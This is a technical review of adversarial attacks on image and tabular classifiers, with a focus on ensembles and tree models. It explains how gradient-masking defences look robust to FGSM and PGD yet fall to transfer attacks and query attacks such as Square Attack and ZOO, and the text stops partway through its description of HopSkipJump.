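# Transfer and black-box query attacks on ensembles of classifiers: how far robustness to gradient attacks extends

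## Classifiers, ensembles and the kinds of attack on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. A photograph of a cat with each pixel made slightly lighter or darker still looks like a cat to a person, but a network that recognised the original may label the altered copy a truck. Researchers described the effect in neural networks around 2013 and have since proposed many defences, but later attacks broke a good share of them.

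A natural defence is an ensemble, in which several classifiers, called members, together give one answer. Some ensembles resist the attacks researchers run most often, which follow the gradient of the model's own loss. It is a separate question whether they also resist an attacker who works on a substitute model, or one who only sends inputs to the target and observes the answers.

### Scores, loss and the gradient

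A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Most of the experiments on images use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) or the much larger ImageNet.

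The loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing it takes little compute with backpropagation, the standard procedure in training.

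### Budgets and norms

Without a limit on the change the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could paste in a picture of a truck. So the definition includes a perturbation budget ε. Given an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is a valid input $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The subscript $p$ names the norm used to measure the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in $L_\infty$. Image files store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences,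 fixed that value along with 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR images and 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. These budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same.

$L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets are not interchangeable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $L_2$ budget. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and ε.

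Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why a change of 8 levels out of 255 can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose the score is $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase is proportional to $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With thousands of inputs, changes too small to notice therefore add up to a large change in the score.

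Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper bound because a better attack can find more errors. Certificates, which are proofs covering all perturbations within the budget, give a lower bound.

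### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from the same 2014 paper and consists of one line:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The attacker checks only whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, then changes all the pixels at once by the full budget, each in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation. It still worked against undefended networks. With a budget of ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues got a maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

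Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection, which brings any point that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. In $L_\infty$ that just means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. The random start lets an attacker rerun the search from elsewhere and keep the worst result for the classifier.

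The extra steps make the attack stronger. With a budget of 8 levels, one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack had an accuracy of 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images. The searches ended at many points far apart, but the loss at those points was nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. This is a reasonable reading of the experiment for the networks they studied, but it covers only attacks that use gradients, and it assumes that following the gradients helps find inputs with high loss.

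### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its architecture, its weights and the rule for combining an ensemble's members. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because computing the gradient requires the weights.

A transfer attacker uses a white-box method to compute a perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and then presents the perturbed input to the target. The attacker needs no access to the target while preparing the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) singles out transfer attacks among black-box attacks for this reason.

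A score-based attacker sends inputs to the target and reads the scores it returns, without seeing its internals. The attacker can tell from these scores whether the latest change to the input helped, even if the predicted label stayed the same.

A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, so it cannot tell whether it is getting closer to an error until the label changes. For this reason, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) classes this as the more restrictive setting.

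Score-based and decision-based attacks are both query attacks, and they suit models that a company offers as an online service. Tests of these attacks limit the number of queries as well as ε. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) allows 500 queries per image, for instance, while other tests allow thousands.

A defence that stops every white-box attack also stops attackers who know less, because an attacker with full knowledge can run their attacks too, including query attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network above, the attack with more knowledge was stronger, as seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when computed on the network itself and 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy. But PGD is only one white-box attack and may make poor use of full knowledge, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who knows less.

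A decision tree compares input features with thresholds, so its output is constant over whole regions and jumps at their boundaries. Even an attacker with a complete copy of a forest of such trees has no useful gradient to follow. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore used the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD on a neural network for detecting cyberattacks, but only black-box methods on the tree ensembles they tested alongside it.

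An attack's success rate on the surrogate is also a poor guide to its success rate after transfer. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for ImageNet-type images, with a budget of 16/255, using an iterated FGSM (essentially PGD without the random start). The perturbations fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. RAP, a method designed for transfer, raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 87.8%. A low success rate for transferred PGD may therefore be due more to how poorly the attack transfers than to how robust the target is.

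### Ways to combine members

An ensemble usually combines its members by averaging their scores for each class and picking the class with the highest average. Zimmer and Karame average the logits, before softmax, but the probabilities can also be averaged. If the members have gradients, the average does too, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on the ensemble as though it were one large network.

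In a majority vote, each member predicts a class and the ensemble returns the most common one. The vote ignores how confident each member was, so a small change to the input leaves the count the same unless it changes a member's prediction. A randomised ensemble instead picks one member at random each time it receives an input and returns that member's prediction, so the same image can get different labels if it is submitted more than once.

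Suppose an attacker has fooled two of an ensemble's five members. A majority vote is still correct, while picking one member at random gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. Averaging the members' outputs may be right or wrong, because two members that are very confident in the same wrong class can outweigh three that only slightly favor the right one.

All three are meant to make an attacker fool many members at once. How much this helps depends on how often the same perturbation fools several members. If a perturbation fooled each of five members independently with probability 0.3, it would fool a majority only about 16% of the time. If the same perturbations always fooled all five, the figure would be 30%, the same as for a single member.

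Goodfellow and colleagues tested early on whether an ensemble resists adversarial examples, using twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. FGSM perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Perturbations aimed at a single member still gave 87.9%, so knowing one network was almost as useful to an attacker as knowing all twelve. The networks were undefended, the perturbation budget was large, and training did nothing to make the members differ from one another, which later ensemble methods try to do.

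### Adversarial training

The defence against which researchers usually measure others changes the training and leaves the number of models alone. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

For each batch of training images, PGD searches for perturbations δ that raise the current network's loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained instead on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% accuracy on such images for robust CIFAR-10 models, against 99.44% for an undefended reference model.

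### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester to choose a step size, a loss and a number of steps, and a poor choice flatters the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove those choices. Their suite, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
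- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search on a different loss, which compares the correct class's logit with that of a chosen wrong class and does not change when all logits grow or shrink by a common factor. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a score-based query attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per image.

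An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

A gradient attack was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matched or beat all three gradient attacks on each of the nine models.

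AutoAttack is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, and RobustBench ranks defences by it. The top model on its CIFAR-10 list for 8/255, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists as number one, reaches 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The second-place model scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Passing the suite is therefore only a minimum requirement, as Croce and Hein intended.

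AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. A query attack's success where attacks with full knowledge of the model fail suggests gradient masking, meaning that gradients mislead the attack while adversarial examples remain nearby. One defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and triggered the warning. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, the defence's robust accuracy fell to 7.4%.

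Croce and colleagues limit the standard test to classifiers that have non-zero gradients and always give the same answer to the same input, because they know of no standard procedure that is reliable for the others. This includes ensembles that average ordinary networks but excludes forests of decision trees, hard majority votes and ensembles that draw their members at random. Anyone who proposes one of the excluded ensembles has to choose the attacks to test it with.

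## Why a zero gradient does not rule out a nearby error

Suppose someone proves that FGSM never fools a certain classifier. For each input the proof concerns a single perturbed point, the one that FGSM computes. Write $A(x)$ for the point that an attack $A$ returns when it starts from the input $x$. An attack-specific guarantee then has the form

$$\arg\max_k f_k(A(x)) = y,$$

while robustness is a claim about the whole budget:

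$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) = y \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Since $A(x)$ is one of the points $z$, robustness implies the guarantee. The reverse does not hold, because the guarantee covers only $A(x)$ and not the other points within the budget. A budget of 8 levels allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, which makes up to about $10^{3780}$ possible images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in testing, where an attacker needs only one way past a defence but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

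Gradient attacks reliably find the worst point within the perturbation budget only where following the gradient leads towards high loss.

### Two members whose gradients cancel

A small ensemble can have an error right beside an input at which its gradient is zero. Let each input have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the scores near one particular input depend only on $x_2$. A positive score means the correct class. The input has $x_2 = 0$, the budget is ε = 0.1, and the two members have the scores

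$$s_A = 1 + 5x_2 - 200x_2^2, \qquad s_B = 1 - 5x_2 - 200x_2^2.$$

Both members score 1 at the input, so both are right, and their slopes there are +5 and −5. If the ensemble averages the scores, the slopes cancel and the average is $1 - 200x_2^2$, whose gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged. Yet at $x_2 = 0.1$ the average is −1, so the ensemble is wrong.

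The gradient describes only the linear part of the score. If the members were linear, with scores $1 + 5x_2$ and $1 - 5x_2$, the cancellation would reflect real robustness, since their average would be 1 everywhere and no perturbation could fool both at once. Here the error comes from the squared term, which contributes nothing to the gradient at $x_2 = 0$.

A zero gradient can help certify robustness, but only together with a bound on the curvature. If the score at the input is $m$, the gradient there is zero, and the second derivative is at most $C$ in absolute value within the budget, then the score at distance $\delta$ is at least $m - C\delta^2/2$. In the example, $m = 1$ and $C = 400$, so this bound guarantees safety only up to $\delta = \sqrt{2/400} \approx 0.071$, which is less than the budget.

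PGD with a random start breaks the averaged ensemble. From a start at $x_2 = 0.03$, for example, the score falls as $x_2$ grows, so every step increases $x_2$ until it reaches 0.1. Any start other than exactly zero ends at 0.1 or −0.1, and both are errors. The ensemble resists FGSM only because its gradient at the input is exactly zero. If member A had a slope of 5.1 there, the average would have a slope of 0.05, and FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient, would move by the full budget and succeed. This difference between a small gradient and a zero gradient comes up again with the theorem on vanishing gradients in Bayesian ensembles.

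If the members vote instead, the gradient of the vote is zero wherever it exists, so PGD stays at its starting point. Member A is wrong when $x_2$ is above 0.084 or below −0.059, and member B is wrong when $x_2$ is above 0.059 or below −0.084. Both are therefore wrong when $|x_2| > 0.084$.

About 16% of random starts land in that outer region by chance, but the success rate falls quickly as features are added. If an error required ten features to lie that close to the edge at once, only about one start in a hundred million would find it. Gradient attacks on real voting ensembles, such as forests of decision trees, also have to rely on chance.

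An attacker with a surrogate can still find the error. If the surrogate resembles member B, the surrogate's slope at the input is negative, so FGSM raises $x_2$ to 0.1, where A scores −0.5 and B scores −1.5, and the vote goes to the wrong class. A surrogate resembling A would send $x_2$ to −0.1, which is also an error. A query attacker doesn't need a surrogate and can confirm the error in one query by submitting $x_2 = 0.1$ and reading the label. Neither attacker uses the ensemble's gradient, so removing it through cancellation and voting doesn't stop them.

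In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) use the term feasible misclassification set for a region within the perturbation budget where every member is wrong. Such regions often existed in their experiments. The ensemble misclassifies any input there, whether it averages labels, takes a vote or picks a member at random, because no member predicts the correct label. Perdomo and Singer also warn that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

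### Networks trained only against FGSM

The numbers in that example were chosen to cancel. Ordinary training can produce misleading gradients without anyone intending it, and in a single network.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied two ImageNet networks adversarially trained only on one-step attacks, at a time when attempts to train on iterated attacks at that scale had failed. One was an Inception v3 from earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and the other was an Inception ResNet v2. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest score, with a budget of 16/256. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had found that iterated attacks still broke the Inception v3 but seldom transferred between networks. They concluded, reasonably at the time, that the network should resist black-box attackers.

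The adversarially trained Inception v3 looked robust against the attack used in its training. It misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images and 26.6% of attacked ones, while an undefended Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% under the same attack. But when Tramèr and colleagues computed the perturbations on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred them, the defended network's error rate rose to 36.3%. The defended Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of 21.4% under the white-box attack and 31.0% under the transferred one.

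Attackers who knew less about the model caused more errors, the opposite of what would normally be expected. On the undefended Inception v3, transfer attacks were less effective than attacks using the model's own gradients, with an error rate of at most 43.8%. The reversal was larger on MNIST, where one network trained on FGSM had an error rate of 3.7% under FGSM computed on the network itself and 29.3% under FGSM computed on a different architecture.

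The explanation lies in what the training rewards. Adversarial training is supposed to lower the highest loss within the budget. With a one-step attack it lowers only the loss at the point that the attack returns, and there are two ways to do that. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend near the training images so that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point:

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}), y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

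The measurements suggest that the defended Inception v3 resists the one-step attack because its gradient points in a misleading direction, which is a form of gradient masking. The one-step attack reached on average only 7% of the loss that an iterated attack found on the defended network, compared with 19% on the ordinary one. The defended network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so small gradients cannot explain the difference. Perturbations computed on the defended networks were also weaker against other networks, which is consistent with the attack having become worse in general.

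As with the two-member average, a random start undoes much of the protection. Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step and half for a single gradient step, which raised the defended Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one gave 58.3%, so for this network the gradient at the image itself was a less effective first step than a random direction.

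### Training on other networks' perturbations

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, trains a single network. The ensemble consists of other, already trained networks that supply some of the perturbed training images. Their weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing its own loss surface. The source of the perturbations switches at random between the current network and the fixed ones from batch to batch.

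To test the result, they transferred five kinds of attack from each of three networks not used in training, and from the three combined. The table gives the highest error rate over these 20 attacks, next to the error rate under the white-box one-step attack.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
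| Inception v3, own perturbations only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, plus two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, plus three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own perturbations only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, plus two other networks' | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

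Within either architecture, the defended network with the best result in the white-box column does worst under transferred attacks. The remedy improved resistance to transferred attacks but raised the error rate under white-box one-step attacks. Error rates under white-box iterated attacks stayed about the same.

In the first round of a 2017 competition, where entrants submitted attacks without access to the defences, the Inception ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 defences. On average over the attacks, it classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly. A defence with a high average can still do badly against particular attacks. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

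Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound for their method. Let $\hat R$ be the network's average loss on the training attackers' examples and $R^*$ its expected loss on those of a future attacker. With high probability,

$$|\hat R - R^*| \;\le\; \text{disc} + 2\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{1/N}\right),$$

where the last two terms shrink as the number of training examples $N$ grows. The term disc measures how differently the training attackers and the future one tell the candidate networks apart. It is small if attacks that hurt one network more than another go on doing so. For an attack that nobody has invented yet, its value is unknown. The theorem therefore covers future attackers who are not "much stronger" than the old ones, and stronger ones came.

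Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended networks base their predictions on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary surrogate fails against them. Their attack optimizes a single perturbation to work on many slightly shifted copies of the image. In practice, it blurs the surrogate's gradient with a 15-by-15 filter before each step, which adds almost no computation.

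"Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks" computed perturbations jointly on four undefended networks, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, whose gradients the attack did not use. Plain FGSM fooled these three networks 27.5%, 23.7% and 13.4% of the time. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, which adds momentum and random resizing, reached 66.0%, 63.3% and 45.9%. Blurring the gradient as well raised these rates to 84.8%, 82.7% and 78.0%.

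The rates have kept rising. An attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) fooled the same three networks 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% of the time using only two surrogates. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) halved the maximum perturbation to 8/255 and still fooled the networks 66.2%, 66.3% and 68.9% of the time. They did this by combining gradients from the image regions their surrogates rely on with gradients from the regions the surrogates neglect.

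The same attack fooled the Inception v3 trained only on its own one-step perturbations 83.7% of the time, and an ordinary Inception v4 80.9% of the time. Ensemble adversarial training thus still gives some protection against a modern transfer attack. Training only on the model's own one-step perturbations seems to give almost none, although the comparison is between different architectures.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

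Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest a gradient attack has failed for want of useful gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
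- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

An attack that makes good use of full knowledge of the model would never, or almost never, show any of these signs. With an unlimited budget, for example, the attacker could replace the whole image, so the attack should succeed. FGSM on the two-member average shows several of the signs, since it stays at $x_2 = 0$ however large the budget. The defended Inception v3 shows the black-box sign, with an error rate of 36.3% under the black-box attack and 26.6% under the white-box attack. AutoAttack makes the same comparison automatically for its warning about Square Attack.

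Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Some designs contain a step with no usable derivative. Some add randomness, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. Others chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. New attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

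Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, but only 67% under perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. This gap in the designers' own results was already a sign that the white-box attack was missing nearby errors. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by using the original encoding to compute the output and a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

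A defence that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients, since Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not catch every case. They also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. When several attacks are used, they recommend counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, a method AutoAttack later adopted. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of the images, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% under this count.

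### A recent case: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

The same gap has reappeared in a defence designed to disrupt gradient attacks. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and reward. For each training image, the procedure draws a class, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise from the network's probabilities. If the class is correct, the update makes it more probable. Otherwise, nothing changes. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary supervised training.

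The main result compares supervised training with reinforcement learning for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 7.0, accuracy was 5.00% after supervised training and 55.77% after reinforcement learning. The paper also reports transfer attacks from several surrogates and a query attack, which many papers on new defences omit. In the table, "adv." means that training also included FGSM perturbations with a budget of 3/255. The transferred perturbations come from PGD with the 7.0 budget.

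| Attack (accuracy that remains) | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adv. | Reinforcement, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_2$, 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| APGD-CE | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| Transfer from the supervised network | – | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
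| Transfer from "supervised, adv." | 7.18% | 7.92% | – | 22.56% |

Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-trained network has its advantage of about 50 points under only one attack in one norm. Perturbations from a supervised network of the same design reduced its accuracy to 8.29%, and even those from a smaller, four-layer surrogate reduced it to 13.44%. The two networks were equally easy to fool with Square Attack. Zou, Singelée and colleagues rightly conclude from these results that reinforcement training makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but does not remove them.

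The $L_2$ results alone should have raised suspicion. A budget of 7.0 is fourteen times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by about 32 levels out of 255. When the budget grew from 0.5 to 2.0, the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell only from 71.17% to 69.05%. Such a small drop for a fourfold increase in budget is on the list of warning signs, though Zou, Singelée and colleagues describe the decline over the full range of budgets as graceful.

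The paper attributes the effect to gradients that are small and keep changing direction. During PGD on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. The changing direction is a plausible cause, but the small size is a less convincing one because the paper's $L_2$ version of PGD rescales every gradient to length one before taking the step.

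They also prove a theorem, and it is an attack-specific guarantee in pure form. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and suppose that it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. After $\tau$ steps of PGD,

$$m(x_\tau) \ge m(x_0) - K\,\|x_\tau - x_0\|_2.$$

If PGD moves back and forth and ends near its starting point, the margin remains. The bound depends on how far this particular search ends from its starting point, but a transferred perturbation can go straight to the edge of the budget. Replacing that distance with ε would turn the inequality into a certificate, but the certificate would also cover attacks that move in a straight line, so the instability of the gradients would no longer help.

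Transfer was much weaker on ResNet-18, a deeper network, where perturbations from the supervised version left the reinforcement-trained one with 66.93% accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the supervised ResNet-18 itself kept 46.08% accuracy under the same PGD attack, even with no defence and a very large perturbation budget. Adversarial training lowered that figure to 28.47%. Zou, Singelée and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself is somewhat robust. A simpler explanation is that PGD, as they configured it, worked poorly on this network and so produced weak perturbations to transfer.

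Adding adversarial training to reinforcement learning gave the best results under both transfer and Square Attack. Under $L_2$ PGD the same addition appeared to do harm, lowering accuracy from 55.77% to 48.63%, so the attack that the defence disrupts again gives the wrong ranking of the networks. The improvement is real, at least relative to the other three networks, but its size is less certain. Square Attack reduced the combined network's accuracy to 32.41%, about 3 points below the 35.4% left by the strongest gradient attack in the suite, and AutoAttack prints its warning at a gap of 0.2 points.

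## Tree ensembles and majority votes under query attacks

The networks trained by reinforcement learning have gradients, even if PGD gains little by following them, but ensembles of decision trees have no useful gradient. Tree ensembles are common in software that detects network intrusions, malware and spam, where each input is a row of features in a table.

Each path through a decision tree's comparisons ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed score. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Boosting grows the trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their scores. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for boosting. Either way, the ensemble's score for a class has the form

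$$F(x) = \sum_t v_t\big(\ell_t(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_t(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$ and $v_t$ gives the score stored there. A small enough change to $x$ leaves every leaf as it was, so the gradient of $F$ is zero wherever it exists.

As with the two-member vote above, FGSM and PGD therefore have no gradient to follow. Every tree ensemble is as accurate under FGSM as on unaltered inputs, whether the nearest misclassified input is far away or just across a threshold. Since all forests are robust to gradient attacks, this robustness doesn't distinguish one forest from another. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) sensibly enter "N/A" for gradient attacks on trees in *CARE*, a test platform for security classifiers.

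A small example helps compare the remaining attacks. Three trees vote, and tree $k$ votes for the wrong class when feature $x_k$ exceeds 0.05. At the input, all three features are zero and all three trees vote correctly. With an $L_\infty$ budget of ε = 0.1, an attacker can give the wrong class a majority by raising any two features to 0.1.

### ZOO: estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient without knowing the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, short for zeroth-order optimization, change one input value at a time by a tiny amount in each direction and compare the results:

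$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001.$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone. The attacker wants to lower $J$, which combines the size of the perturbation with the correct class's lead in log-probability.

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for an ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. On large images, it also starts with a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and later concentrates on the regions where the changes have been largest. Against neural networks, it did about as well as the strongest white-box attack at the time.

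On trees, the two queries usually return the same score, because a change of 0.0001 seldom crosses a threshold. In the example, the nearest threshold is 0.05 away, so all three estimates are zero. If a threshold does lie within 0.0001 and $J$ jumps by 0.01 there, the estimated slope is 0.01/0.0002 = 50, although $J$ may then stay constant over a much larger distance. Repeating the queries at the same points does not help, because the scores stay the same.

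### Square Attack: random search with large steps

Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack, never estimates a slope. As Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it for $L_\infty$, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changing its colour channels by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change in each colour channel within it to +ε or −ε.
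3. Query the new image and compute the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Keep the change if this margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Nearly every pixel value therefore stays at the edge of the budget throughout the search, and each change moves a value by up to 2ε. Steps this large cross thresholds that ZOO's smaller steps don't cross. Suppose the search in the three-tree example starts with all features at −0.1. Moving feature 1 to 0.1 reduces the correct votes from three to two, so the attack keeps the change. Moving feature 2 as well makes the ensemble misclassify the input.

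This works only if the ensemble returns the vote shares. If it returns just the winning label, moving feature 1 doesn't change the output, so the attack undoes the move. The attack can then succeed only with a single change that flips the votes of two trees at once.

Square Attack's square perturbations suit convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together. Columns in a table have no such neighbourhood, so only the attack's random search and large steps are useful on tabular data. Andriushchenko and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a smooth function, which excludes trees, so the case for using the attack on trees rests on experiments.

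### HopSkipJump: finding the boundary from labels

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the predicted label. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as the original image blended with enough random noise, and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

The first step is bisection. The attacker queries the midpoint between the original and the misclassified input, keeps whichever half contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

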